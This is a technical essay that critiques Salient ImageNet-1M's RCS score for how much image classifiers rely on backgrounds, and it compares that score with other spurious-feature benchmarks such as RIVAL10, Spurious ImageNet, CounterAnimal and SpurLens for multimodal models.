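The standard ResNet-50 and its robust $\epsilon = 3$ version swap ranks when the scoring formula changes. Noise on the object lowers accuracy 4.5 times as much as noise elsewhere for the standard network and 5.1 times as much for the robust one. By this measure, the robust network depends slightly more on the object. Its RCS is lower mainly because it makes more mistakes on clean images.

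With ResNet-18, the robust network does worse than the standard one under either formula, with a ratio of 4.1 compared to 5.5. This pair therefore supports the claim that adversarial training increases reliance on the surroundings, but the other pair supports it only if one accepts a ceiling of 100%.

The oddest result is that RCS ranks ViT-T/16 above Swin-S. Among the transformers, ViT-T/16 has the highest RCS but the lowest ratio of the two drops, 2.0. Noise on the surroundings alone makes it misclassify 40% of the images it otherwise gets right. Swin-S has a ratio of 9.5 and loses half a point of accuracy to the same noise, but its RCS is less than half as high. It is hard to argue that ViT-T/16 relies less on backgrounds than Swin-S, as their RCS values imply.

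ViT-T/16's score doesn't change under the revised formula because its accuracy under noise on the object is close to the floor, where both formulas reduce to $(a_C - a_S)/(a_C + a_S)$. This compares the accuracy remaining under each kind of noise, 36.8% and 11.7%. Comparing the accuracy lost instead would lower the model's score to 0.34, the lowest of all. A fairer test would use weaker noise that keeps its accuracy further from the floor.

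### Where the revised score breaks down

The revised score divides by the sum of the drops, so it is undefined if both drops are zero and unstable if they are tiny. If noise outside the core had lowered Swin-S's accuracy by one point instead of half a point, its ratio would have fallen from 9.5 to about 4.5 and its score from 0.81 to about 0.63. The same half-point change would have moved ResNet-50's score by only 0.02.

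Negative drops, where noise raises accuracy, are a worse problem. EfficientNet-B4 gains accuracy from noise outside the core, and in the divisor this gain nearly cancels its loss from noise on the core. Its score is therefore about 10 on a scale that should end at 1. ResNeXt-50 scores 1.47, Wide ResNet-50 scores 1.05 and ResNet-34 scores 1.02. Clean accuracy is evidently not a strict ceiling, since noise can raise accuracy above it. One can cap these scores at 1 or leave out the four models, but neither choice is principled, so group averages should be reported both ways.

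A score based on a ratio also hides how large the drops are. *Addressing Neural Network Robustness with Mixup and Targeted Labeling Adversarial Training* (2020) warns of a related problem with dividing accuracy on altered images by accuracy on clean ones. An untrained network that guesses at random would get a perfect robustness score, since no alteration could make it worse. As a precaution, the paper compares such scores only between models with similar clean accuracy.

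That precaution helps with the robust networks because mild adversarial training barely changes clean accuracy in this table. The $\epsilon = 1$ ResNet-50 is within 0.6 points of the standard one and scores slightly higher under both formulas (0.48 against 0.46, and 0.67 against 0.63). The ResNet-18 clean accuracies are within about a point. The $\epsilon = 1$ version is very slightly ahead on RCS, where both round to 0.42, but clearly behind on the revised score (0.62 against 0.69). So even when clean accuracy is nearly matched, whether the robust model scores higher or lower than the standard one depends on the network and the formula.

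The ceiling will continue to matter for robust models. *VanillaBench* (2026) finds that robust models are still less accurate on clean images than the best ordinary models on all four of its benchmark tracks. Part of that difference arises because the robust models have weaker architectures, but RCS would count all of it against them.

I would not treat the revised score as the true measure of reliance.

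The alternative formula makes the same assumptions about masks and noise as RCS and changes only the ceiling. It is useful as a check, because a finding that disappears under an equally reasonable formula was not well supported.

### Which findings survive

Recomputing the group averages gives the following:

| Comparison | RCS | Revised score |
|---|---|---|
| Convolutional networks / transformers | 0.41 / 0.24 | 0.66 or 0.72 / 0.55 |
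| Standard / robust ResNets | 0.44 / 0.38 | 0.66 / 0.64 |
| CLIP ResNets / CLIP transformers | 0.25 / 0.13 | 0.49 / 0.40 |
| ViT with 16-pixel / 32-pixel patches | 0.29 / 0.19 | 0.53 / 0.43 |
| Supervised / self-supervised transformers | 0.23 / 0.33 | 0.57 / 0.55 |
| Supervised / self-supervised ResNet-50s | 0.46 / 0.31 | 0.63 / 0.55 |

The convolutional average is 0.66 without the four models that gained accuracy and 0.72 with their scores capped at 1. The transformer average for RCS is 0.24, but Singla and colleagues report 0.23. Leaving out ViT-T/16 would give 0.23, which may explain the difference. The 0.44 for standard ResNets covers only ResNet-18 and ResNet-50, the two sizes with robust counterparts.

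The main finding, that convolutional networks score higher than transformers, still holds under the revised score, but the gap is much smaller. Averages on two different scales are hard to compare, so we can compare each convolutional network with each transformer in the table. In these 440 pairs, the convolutional network has the higher RCS 88% of the time and the higher revised score 82% of the time. The median convolutional network has about twice the RCS of the median transformer (0.43 against 0.21), but its revised score is only about a sixth higher (0.65 against 0.56). Two of the three Swin transformers also score higher than most of the convolutional networks, so "transformers" may be too broad a category.

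CLIP's transformers stay at or near the bottom of the ranking. CLIP ViT-B/16 is now level with ViT-S/32, an ordinary transformer with larger patches, so the low scores are less peculiar to CLIP than they appear under RCS. The effect of patch size also remains.

The claim about adversarial training does not hold in general. The averages differ by 0.02, with one pair of architectures differing in each direction, which is no evidence of an overall effect. Singla and colleagues also noted that self-supervision, in which a network learns its features without labels, raised the scores of transformers by about 0.10 but lowered those of ResNets. Under the revised formula, the rise for transformers disappears and the fall for ResNets remains, so there are no longer opposite effects to explain.

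Regardless of the scoring formula, EfficientNet-B4 and Inception-V4 differ by only 0.37 points in clean accuracy but by 9.23 points in core accuracy, so clean accuracy alone does not predict how accurate a model will be when the surroundings are noisy.

### Test images that most models had already seen

The formula can correct only for what the accuracies measure, and the comparison between models is uneven. Most of them were trained on the test images and their labels, because those images come from ImageNet's training set.

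DeiT-B's clean accuracy on Salient ImageNet-1M is 95.8%, 14 points higher than the 81.8% that *Training data-efficient image transformers & distillation through attention* (2020), the paper that introduced DeiT, reports on ImageNet's usual test images. Some of the difference may come from the choice of images, since photographs that strongly activate a class's features are probably easier than average.

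Zero-shot CLIP, by contrast, is not trained on ImageNet, as Shi, Carlini and colleagues (2023) confirm in *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data*. It may still have seen some of the photographs. OpenAI has not released the training data, so outsiders have to rely on the company's own analysis of overlap (*Multimodal Deep Learning*, 2023). But CLIP did not learn ImageNet's labels for those photographs, and that alone lowers its clean accuracy. In the original CLIP paper, *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), adapting the model to ImageNet with labels raised its ImageNet accuracy by 9.2 points.

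RCS turns CLIP's lower clean accuracy into a lower score. The revised score might have the opposite bias, because it measures drops from a baseline that unfamiliar images have already lowered. Shi and colleagues found a similar problem with effective robustness, which is a model's accuracy on unusual images minus the accuracy predicted from its clean accuracy. When the clean images came from ImageNet, models trained on captioned photographs looked more robust than models trained on ImageNet. The order reversed when the clean images came from the captioned collection. Each group looked better when the clean test didn't match its training data, because its low clean accuracy led to a low prediction that was easy to exceed.

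They solved this by predicting from both clean accuracies at once. In another comparison, between models trained on ImageNet and models trained on CIFAR-10, this reduced the ImageNet models' apparent advantage on one test set from 3.91 points to 0.56. Nobody has done the equivalent for RCS, so the size of CLIP's disadvantage is uncertain, although CLIP's rank is stable.

The test can still be useful when its images overlap with the training data. Moayeri and colleagues acknowledge the same leakage in RIVAL10 and reply that they want to know what information a model uses, not how accurate it is. That is a fair defence when all the models have seen the images, but not when only some have.

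Fixing this would take fairly little work. Singla and colleagues mention that the mask network can produce core masks for any image, so a tester could make masks for ImageNet's 50,000 validation images and repeat the test there. The tester could also train a final layer for CLIP on ImageNet labels, as Singla and colleagues did for the other self-supervised models. If CLIP's score stayed low, neither unfamiliar labels nor the text side of the model could be the main reason.

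Familiarity with the test images may interact with the ceiling. Singla and colleagues trained an ordinary ResNet-50 without those images, and its RCS is much higher than that of the pretrained ResNet-50. On the revised score, however, the two are almost equal, at 0.62 and 0.63. Much of the new network's apparent advantage may therefore come from the RCS formula, which scores a model near the floor differently from one near the ceiling.

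### Differences in training recipes

The groups also differ in how their models were trained. DeiT's training recipe mixes pairs of images, pastes pieces of one image into another, applies random distortions, and erases a random part of the image with a probability of 0.25. The DeiT paper lists none of these for the original ViT-B, which was trained on a larger dataset. Random erasing fills the erased area with either zeros or values drawn from a normal distribution (*A Light Recipe to Train Robust Vision Transformers*, 2022). The second option looks much like the noise in the test.

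DeiT and ViT share an architecture, so comparing them should show what the recipe does. Unfortunately the answer depends on the formula at every size:

| Size | RCS, DeiT / ViT | Revised score, DeiT / ViT |
|---|---|---|
| Tiny | 0.20 / 0.52 | 0.55 / 0.52 |
| Small | 0.20 / 0.31 | 0.57 / 0.53 |
| Base | 0.22 / 0.27 | 0.57 / 0.54 |

RCS fits Singla and colleagues' conjecture about the harm of heavy augmentation, and the revised score doesn't.

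Some convolutional networks may also have been trained on images with added noise. Singla and colleagues took nearly all their weights from timm, a public library of image models. Hugging Face's *timm documentation* gives a recipe for ResNeXt-50 that, with a probability of 0.4, fills up to three rectangles in an image with random pixel noise. A recipe for EfficientNet-B0 does the same with one rectangle and a probability of 0.2. These two models are among those least harmed by noise outside the core: ResNeXt-50 gained accuracy and EfficientNet-B0 lost 1.3 points. Singla and colleagues don't name the versions of the weights they used, so training on noise is only a plausible explanation for these results. Training the same architecture with and without noisy rectangles, and changing nothing else, would test it.

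### How to report uncertain ranks

The table of 42 models reports RCS to four digits but gives no margins of error. Six models, from VGG19 to the standard ResNet-50, have scores within 0.02 of one another. *Finite-Sample Valid Rank Confidence Sets* (2025) notes that estimates easily put such close values in the wrong order, and recommends reporting a set of plausible ranks for each item.

One way to get such sets uses paired comparisons, as in *Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks* (2026). Applied to RCS, it would go like this:

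1. Draw a new sample of classes from the test set, with repetition, and then a new sample of images within each class. Score all 42 models on the same sample.
2. Repeat this perhaps 1,000 times and record the difference in score for every pair of models.
3. Compute an interval for each difference, wide enough to allow for the number of comparisons. There are 861 pairs, so at the usual 5% level about 43 would appear to differ by chance even if no models did.
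4. For each model, count how many others are clearly better and how many are clearly worse. With 3 clearly better and 30 clearly worse, its rank is somewhere from 4th to 12th.

*Prompt-Dependent Ranking of Large Language Models with Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) calls the order of two models "statistically unresolved" if the interval for the difference between them contains zero. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark of language models for German public administration, uses a similar resampling method to report a top tier of models that the data cannot separate. A tier would describe the six models above more accurately than ranks 6 to 11.

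With so many test images, resampling them would probably give small intervals, but those intervals would describe only these particular sets of weights. A claim about ResNet-50s in general also has to allow for differences between training runs. The only evidence on these differences comes from the networks that Singla and colleagues trained themselves, four times per method. The RCS of the ordinary networks had a spread of ±0.035. Training with noise outside the core raised the average by 0.07, but with a spread of ±0.102, so the benefit of noise alone is unclear. Noise and the penalty together raised it by 0.14 with a spread of ±0.063, which is more convincing. The revised formula barely changes these averages, because all four methods produce networks near the floor. If the pretrained models vary by even 0.035 between runs, many neighbours in the ranking could swap places after retraining.

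Resampling also doesn't reveal errors that come from the design of the test, so the tester has to vary the design to find them. Three noise levels, four amounts of mask dilation, two sets of images (the current ones and the held-out validation images) and two formulas would produce 48 versions of the ranking. Both formulas can be applied to the same results, so the models would go through 24 rounds of testing.

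A tester can publish each model's highest and lowest rank across the 48 rankings, along with the settings that produced them, and count how often each general claim holds. Averaging the rankings or treating them as a random sample would be a mistake, since strong noise and weak noise test partly different things. Changing only the formula moves the standard ResNet-50 between 11th and 15th, Swin-S between 9th and 31st, and ViT-T/16 between 4th and 35th.

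## Whether other kinds of test rank models the same way

Changing the noise level, the masks or the formula shows how much a ranking depends on those choices, but every version is still a noise test. Ranking the models with a different kind of test is a better check. In measurement theory, convergent validity is agreement between different tests of the same property. This agreement is stronger evidence when the tests have little in common. For example, two written exams may rank students the same way partly because both reward fast writing, so agreement between an exam and an interview would be better evidence of what the students know.

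### What RIVAL10 and Salient ImageNet-1M share

Singla and colleagues find it encouraging that their larger test supports the findings on RIVAL10. In both tests, strongly robust ResNets score below standard ones, DeiTs score below the original vision transformers, and wider patches lower a transformer's score.

People drew RIVAL10's masks, so badly fitting heatmaps can't explain these shared results. The noise still could, because both tests add Gaussian noise and compute the score from the two accuracies with the same formula. For example, if wide patches average out the noise, that could lower the score in both tests whatever the model relies on. Both tests also use photographs from ImageNet, and Moayeri and Feizi worked on both studies. The agreement between the tests is therefore good evidence that the results are repeatable, but much weaker evidence that the scores measure reliance.

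Singla and colleagues consider their own test the stronger of the two, because it is larger and because the RIVAL10 test replaces each model's final layer with one for ten broad classes. A new final layer can change how much a model relies on a cue, which is what the test is supposed to measure. Suppose a network gives "drake" 1 point for a bill and 3 points for water. On RIVAL10 it has to tell birds from ships, which are also surrounded by water, so the new layer might give "bird" 3 points for a bill and none for water. Noise on the water would then have little effect, and the test would understate the original network's reliance on water. The test can also overstate reliance on a cue such as sky, which helps to tell planes from trucks but is little use for telling one kind of aircraft from another.

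Salient ImageNet-1M tests CLIP zero-shot, and Singla and colleagues suspect that the text side of the model lowers its score. The new layer trained for RIVAL10 has the advantage of testing CLIP without text, in the same way as every other model. Moayeri and colleagues still find that CLIP training seems to lower foreground sensitivity in both ResNets and transformers, so the text side can't be the whole explanation.

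### Sorting photographs by how much of a cue they show

Some photographs of otters show a lot of water and others show none, so a tester can compare a model's accuracy on the two groups without altering a pixel. Moayeri, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Spuriosity Rankings*, do this for the 357 ImageNet classes with at least one labelled spurious feature. They score each image $x$ of class $c$ by its "spuriosity":

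$$\frac{1}{|S(c)|}\sum_{i \in S(c)} \frac{r_i(x)-\mu_{ic}}{\sigma_{ic}}$$

$S(c)$ is the set of spurious features for the class, $r_i(x)$ is the activation of feature $i$ in the robust network behind Salient ImageNet, and $\mu_{ic}$ and $\sigma_{ic}$ are the feature's mean and standard deviation within the class. An image that is 2 standard deviations above the class average on water and 0.5 above it on reeds has a spuriosity of 1.25.

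The spurious gap is a model's accuracy on the ten validation images of each class ranked highest for spuriosity minus its accuracy on the ten ranked lowest. All 89 models had a positive gap, mostly between 10 and 30 percentage points. To compare models of different accuracy, the researchers calculated effective robustness, which here is a model's accuracy on the low-spuriosity images minus the accuracy predicted from its performance on the high-spuriosity images.

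Zero-shot CLIP models had the highest effective robustness and adversarially trained ResNets the lowest. (A sentence in the paper's introduction reverses the two, but its results and appendix match the order given here.) Other differences between groups were small. The variance of the gap was about three times as large between classes as between models. Models tended to have large gaps on the same classes, with an average correlation of 0.69 between pairs of models.

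The same study gives some support to the complaint about RIVAL10's final layer, since changing only a model's final layer can evidently change its measured reliance a great deal. When the researchers retrained only the final layer of five varied models, on the 100 lowest-spuriosity training images of each class, the models' gaps shrank by 10 to 20 points and their overall accuracy fell by 1 to 3 points. Retraining on randomly chosen images did not close the gaps.

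Singla and Feizi are among the authors, and the appendix contains a frank case against the noise test that they had introduced. It makes three objections:

- Noisy regions are unnatural, so a model may behave differently when a real photograph lacks the usual cue.
- The results are too sensitive to the strength of the noise and to how one measures that strength.
- Some models train on noisy images, so a fall in accuracy under noise is not a fair way to compare models.

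The objections are to their original 2021 version, which did not correct for noise robustness. RCS was meant to address the last objection, but it does not address the other two.

Photographs sorted by a spurious feature may differ in other ways that could lower accuracy. An otter photographed away from water may also be in a zoo, half hidden or seen from an odd angle. The average accuracy gap between high- and low-spuriosity images can also hide reliance, because negative gaps lower the average even where a spurious feature caused the mistakes. Models were on average 54.2 points less accurate on high-spuriosity images of car wheels, because those images show much of the car and models named the car instead. Such negative gaps occurred in 15.7% of classes.

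The choice of detector is also a problem, at least for judging robust models. Moayeri, Wang and colleagues report that they downloaded the detector from Salman and colleagues' 2020 release and that it is the network used to find the features in Salient ImageNet. The $\epsilon = 3$ ResNet-50 among the 42 models ranked by RCS comes from the same release, so it is almost certainly the network that made the masks. A spuriosity ranking puts this network at a disadvantage, because the high-ranked images are those in which its own spurious features are most active, and those features mostly raise its score for the right class. Part of its gap therefore comes from its use as the detector, and other robust ResNets may have the same problem to some degree.

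### Showing the cue without the object

Spurious ImageNet is a simpler test. It checks, for example, whether a model predicts "hummingbird" when the picture contains only a bird feeder. Neuhaus and colleagues chose 100 classes and, for each, collected 75 photographs that show a spurious feature but not the object. Two people had to agree that the object was absent.

A model's score for a class is the area under the curve (AUC), which here is the chance that a random test image of the class gets a higher probability for that class than a random image showing only the cue. Suppose four hummingbird photographs get probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.2, and three feeders get 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The hummingbird has the higher value in 10 of the 12 pairs, so the AUC is 0.83. The overall score is the average over the 100 classes:

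| Model | Trained on ImageNet only | Pre-trained on ImageNet-21k first |
|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-L (convolutional) | 0.803 | 0.910 |
| ViT-B (transformer) | 0.850 | 0.917 |
| Robust ResNet-50 used by Neuhaus and colleagues | 0.630 | – |
| Robust ResNet-50 behind Salient ImageNet | 0.651 | – |

ImageNet-21k is larger than ImageNet and has many more classes, including classes for some of the cues, such as bird feeders and flags. Pre-training on it raises both scores by more than the difference between the two architectures. A standard ResNet-50 scores 0.851, about the same as the transformer, so there is no consistent gap between the families. A vision transformer pre-trained with CLIP's method on two billion captioned images, then given an ImageNet output layer, scores 0.912. This is much better than most models trained on ImageNet alone, but no better than the models pre-trained on ImageNet-21k.

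Adversarial training looks very harmful here, though several things exaggerate the difference. The robust networks classify only about 58% of ordinary test images correctly, and a model that gives real hummingbirds a low probability will have a low AUC even if feeders don't fool it. The selection of images also puts the robust networks at a disadvantage. Neuhaus and colleagues sorted candidate photographs by a feature in their own robust ResNet-50 and kept those that at least two of four networks mistook for the class. The four were that ResNet-50, a ResNeXt-101, an EfficientNet-B5 and a ConvNeXt-B. All are convolutional, so the benchmark consists of pictures known to fool convolutional networks. This may partly explain the low score of ConvNeXt-L, a larger version of ConvNeXt-B.

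The AUC also misses some errors. If every feeder got a probability of 0.6 for "hummingbird" and every hummingbird got 0.9, the AUC would be a perfect 1, even though the model would classify every feeder as a hummingbird.

The correction, SpuFix, offers a way to check the benchmark. It removes whatever a spurious feature adds to the class score:

$$f_k^{\text{SpuFix}}(x) = f_k(x) - \sum_{l \in S_k} \max\big(\alpha_l(x),\, 0\big)$$

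Here $f_k(x)$ is the original score for class $k$, $S_k$ is the set of spurious components for that class, and $\alpha_l(x)$ is the contribution of component $l$. If leaves contribute 4 points to a koala score of 12, SpuFix lowers the score to 8. If they contribute −1, the score stays at 12. A valid test of reliance should detect the change, and the average AUC of the robust ResNet-50 does rise from 0.630 to 0.763, while its ordinary accuracy falls by 0.6 points. The average AUC of VOLO-D5, a recent transformer-like model, rises from 0.882 to 0.907.

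This is slightly circular, since the same values of $\alpha_l$ helped select the images. Neuhaus and colleagues therefore also gathered ten photographs each for hummingbird, gondola and flagpole without using any model. On these, SpuFix lowered the average probability of the wrong class from 0.57 to 0.13 for hummingbird, from 0.61 to 0.13 for gondola and from 0.70 to 0.05 for flagpole. Running a noise test before and after SpuFix would be an equally good check on RCS, which ought to rise after the fix.

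### Animals in unusual places and swapped backgrounds

All the tests so far start from cues learned on ImageNet. They may overstate CLIP's robustness, because CLIP learned from other pictures and may have picked up other cues. Wang, Lin and colleagues built the CounterAnimal dataset to correct for this in *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features* (2024). The dataset contains photographs of 45 kinds of animal from the nature-observation app iNaturalist, divided by whether the background is common or uncommon for that animal. *SwordBench* (2026), which reuses the dataset, gives polar bears on grass as an example of an uncommon background.

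Wang and colleagues paired common backgrounds with uncommon ones on which a CLIP model's accuracy was much lower. Other CLIP models also did worse on the uncommon backgrounds, while ImageNet-trained models were much less affected. This is the reverse of the spuriosity result, at least partly because the backgrounds were chosen using a CLIP model. Cues that fool one CLIP model are likely to fool others, just as the cues in Spurious ImageNet are likely to fool convolutional networks.

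It is also unclear how much of the drop comes from the background. *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (2025) tests CLIP models with and without OCCAM, a method that separates the object from its surroundings before classifying it. For two large models, the accuracy gap between the two sets of photographs stayed at around 10% and 6% whether or not OCCAM was used. Removing the background should have narrowed the gap if the background had caused it. *Concept Regions Matter* (2025) attributes the drop mainly to changes in viewpoint and scale, and to confusion between similar classes.

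Generated images can vary factors such as background one at a time, which found photographs can't. *Concept Regions Matter* introduces COVAR, a benchmark that synthesises these variations for each kind of object, and tests 18 versions of CLIP on it. An ideal counterfactual image would show the same polar bear in the same pose, on grass instead of snow. As with inpainting, the generator may also change the bear or leave traces that a classifier can detect.

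*Noise or Signal*, by Xiao and colleagues, introduces ImageNet-9, which sorts ImageNet pictures into nine broad classes and pastes each object onto a background from another picture. The main measure is accuracy on backgrounds from the object's own class minus accuracy on backgrounds from a random class. Both sets of pictures are cut and pasted in the same way, so much of the damage from rough edges should cancel. With backgrounds chosen to be as misleading as possible, models misclassified up to 87.5% of pictures even though they could classify the objects correctly. More accurate models tended to depend less on backgrounds.

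Using nine broad classes raises the same concern as using RIVAL10's ten, because a model needs little detail to tell them apart. The original study also doesn't cover transformers or CLIP, which Moayeri and colleagues note did not exist yet.

### Where the verdicts agree

| Test | Transformers against convolutional networks | CLIP against ImageNet-trained models | Adversarial training | What shaped the test |
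|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salient ImageNet-1M | Transformers rely more on surroundings | CLIP transformers rely on them most | More reliance under RCS | Features of a robust ResNet-50 |
| RIVAL10 | Depends on noise level | CLIP training increases reliance | More reliance | Masks drawn by people |
| Spuriosity rankings | Little difference | Zero-shot CLIP is most robust | Least robust | Features of the same robust ResNet-50 |
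| Spurious ImageNet | No consistent difference | Similar to other large-scale pre-training | Much more reliance | Errors of four convolutional networks, one of them robust |
| CounterAnimal | – | CLIP is more affected | – | Errors of a CLIP model |

Only the noise tests support the claim that transformers rely more on spurious features, and even on RIVAL10 it holds only at low noise. The simplest explanation is that the two model families process noise differently, and I would not repeat the claim as a general fact about transformers.

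The tests disagree about CLIP. Salient ImageNet-1M ranks CLIP's transformers last, while the spuriosity rankings put zero-shot CLIP first. Both tests take their features from the same network, so the source of the cues can't explain the conflict. The test images might, because Salient ImageNet-1M's RCS measure uses images that most ImageNet models were trained on, while the spuriosity rankings use held-out validation images.

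Results for CLIP also depend on how one turns it into a classifier. Moayeri, Wang and colleagues found that its effective robustness dropped significantly once they trained a final layer on ImageNet labels. *From What to How* (2025) similarly finds CLIP more robust to spurious cues than linear classifiers, in a test that includes 50 cues from Neuhaus and colleagues. CLIP did much worse with ambiguous names, such as "crane", and with words written in the picture. Whether CLIP relies on spurious features is probably too broad a question, since the answer depends on the output layer and on whose cues one tests.

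The tests come closest to agreeing on adversarial training. Adversarially trained models do worse on four tests, two of which use no noise. But both noise-free tests use a robust ResNet-50 to find the cues, which puts robust models at a disadvantage, and the average difference on Salient ImageNet-1M nearly disappears under the revised scoring formula. Strong adversarial training probably increases reliance on surroundings in ResNets. A spuriosity ranking based on cues that people had labelled directly would provide much stronger evidence.

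### Benchmarks that disagree about training methods

Benchmarks that rank methods for reducing reliance also disagree. In *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks*, Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun (2024) compared results for 22 training methods. One benchmark was Waterbirds, where birds usually but not always appear against the expected background of land or water. The best method on Waterbirds was the second worst on NICO++, another image benchmark.

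They propose three requirements for a valid benchmark. Ordinary training should do clearly worse on some groups of images than on others, for example on waterbirds over land. Different methods should get different scores. And the benchmark should agree most with others that pose a similar difficulty. They measure this difficulty by

$$K = \log \frac{P(\text{labels of the worst group} \mid \text{reweighted model})}{P(\text{labels of the worst group} \mid \text{ordinary model})}$$

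The reweighted model gives rare groups more weight in training, which discourages it from using the spurious cue. If it gave an image's true label a probability of 0.8 and the ordinary model gave it 0.2, the ratio of the two probabilities would be 4 and its natural logarithm about 1.39. A high $K$ means that the cue is what makes the task hard. As a check, noise was added to the backgrounds in Waterbirds, which made the cue less useful and lowered $K$, and noise on the birds raised it.

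Five of the benchmarks show the range of results. The first two columns of figures are standard deviations in percentage points, and the last shows how quickly agreement with other benchmarks falls as their $K$ moves further away, so higher is better:

| Benchmark | Spread between groups | Spread between methods | Convergent validity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 12.65 | 5.31 | 0.41 |
| CelebA (hair colour in faces) | 23.61 | 13.90 | 0.34 |
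| CheXpert (chest X-rays) | 31.52 | 22.94 | 0.33 |
| MultiNLI (pairs of sentences) | 10.81 | 10.89 | −0.04 |
| ImageNet-9 | 0.65 | 2.16 | 0.03 |

ImageNet-9 meets none of the three requirements. This is a serious problem for anyone who uses it to choose a training method, but it is weaker evidence about background swapping, because Bell and colleagues use the worst accuracy in any group of ImageNet-9's original pictures rather than the difference in accuracy between matching and random backgrounds. They also don't rank ready-made models.

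They advise picking the benchmark whose $K$ is closest to that of one's own data. In six of eight trials, the best method on the closest benchmark beat the method with the best overall average. No similar guidance exists yet for the tests in this section, but an easy first step would be to run one set of models through all of them and correlate the rankings.

### Multimodal language models

Models that give written answers to questions about pictures have no fixed list of 1,000 classes, so RCS doesn't apply to them directly. *SpurLens* (Hosseini, Nawathe and colleagues, 2025) adapts the sorting method instead. For each object, GPT-4 suggests up to 32 things that often appear with it, and an object detector ranks photographs by how clearly they show each of those things. The researchers then use three differently worded yes-or-no questions to ask the model whether it sees the object in the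 50 or 100 photographs at each end of the ranking.

They do this for photographs with the object, where "yes" is right, and for photographs without it, where "yes" is a hallucination. For every model and object they report the cue with the largest effect. A 2026 revision adds Qwen3.5:

| Model | Recognition lost without the cue, Hard ImageNet | Recognition lost without the cue, COCO | Hallucinations with / without the cue, ImageNet |
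|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL | 5.9 points | 15.2 points | 12.1% / 0.5% |
| Qwen3.5 | 9.7 | 10.5 | 18.8% / 1.9% |
| Llama-3.2 | 15.0 | 14.8 | 9.0% / 0.5% |
| LLaVA-v1.6 | 13.2 | 16.0 | 18.4% / 1.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 12.6 | 20.4 | 5.2% / 0.2% |

GPT-4o-mini loses the most recognition on COCO, a collection of everyday scenes, but hallucinates least on ImageNet. Qwen2-VL has the smallest loss on Hard ImageNet but not on COCO. So even within one study, the ranking of the models depends on the images and the kind of error. Hosseini and colleagues say their results can't directly compare models. Each model is tested on its own worst cue, and picking the largest of many effects somewhat exaggerates every model's result, although a comparison with a random baseline suggests that the effects are real.

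The researchers also removed the object by dropping its tokens. Qwen2-VL still reported the object in 50.2% of the Hard ImageNet pictures with the strongest cues and 37.2% of those with the weakest, compared with 6.6% of completely black images. The 13-point difference between strong and weak cues is the better estimate of the chosen cue's effect. The high rate with weak cues may come from other parts of the scene or, as the researchers also suspect, from the unnatural gap in the input.

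Warnings in the prompt hardly helped. When the researchers gave Llama-3.2 a list of possible spurious cues, its hallucination rate on pictures with the cue fell from 11.0% to 4.8%, but its recognition of objects that were present also fell, from 95.1% to 73.3%. Both drops came mostly from the model answering "yes" less often. Simple classifiers trained on the output of a vision encoder, the part of such a system that processes the image, also had a gap of about 6 points on Hard ImageNet, so the language component is not the only source of the problem.

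Qwen3.5, released in February 2026, is the newest model in any of these comparisons, and the version tested has only 9 billion parameters. It still relies measurably on spurious cues. No one has published results from any of these tests for the largest multimodal models of late 2026.
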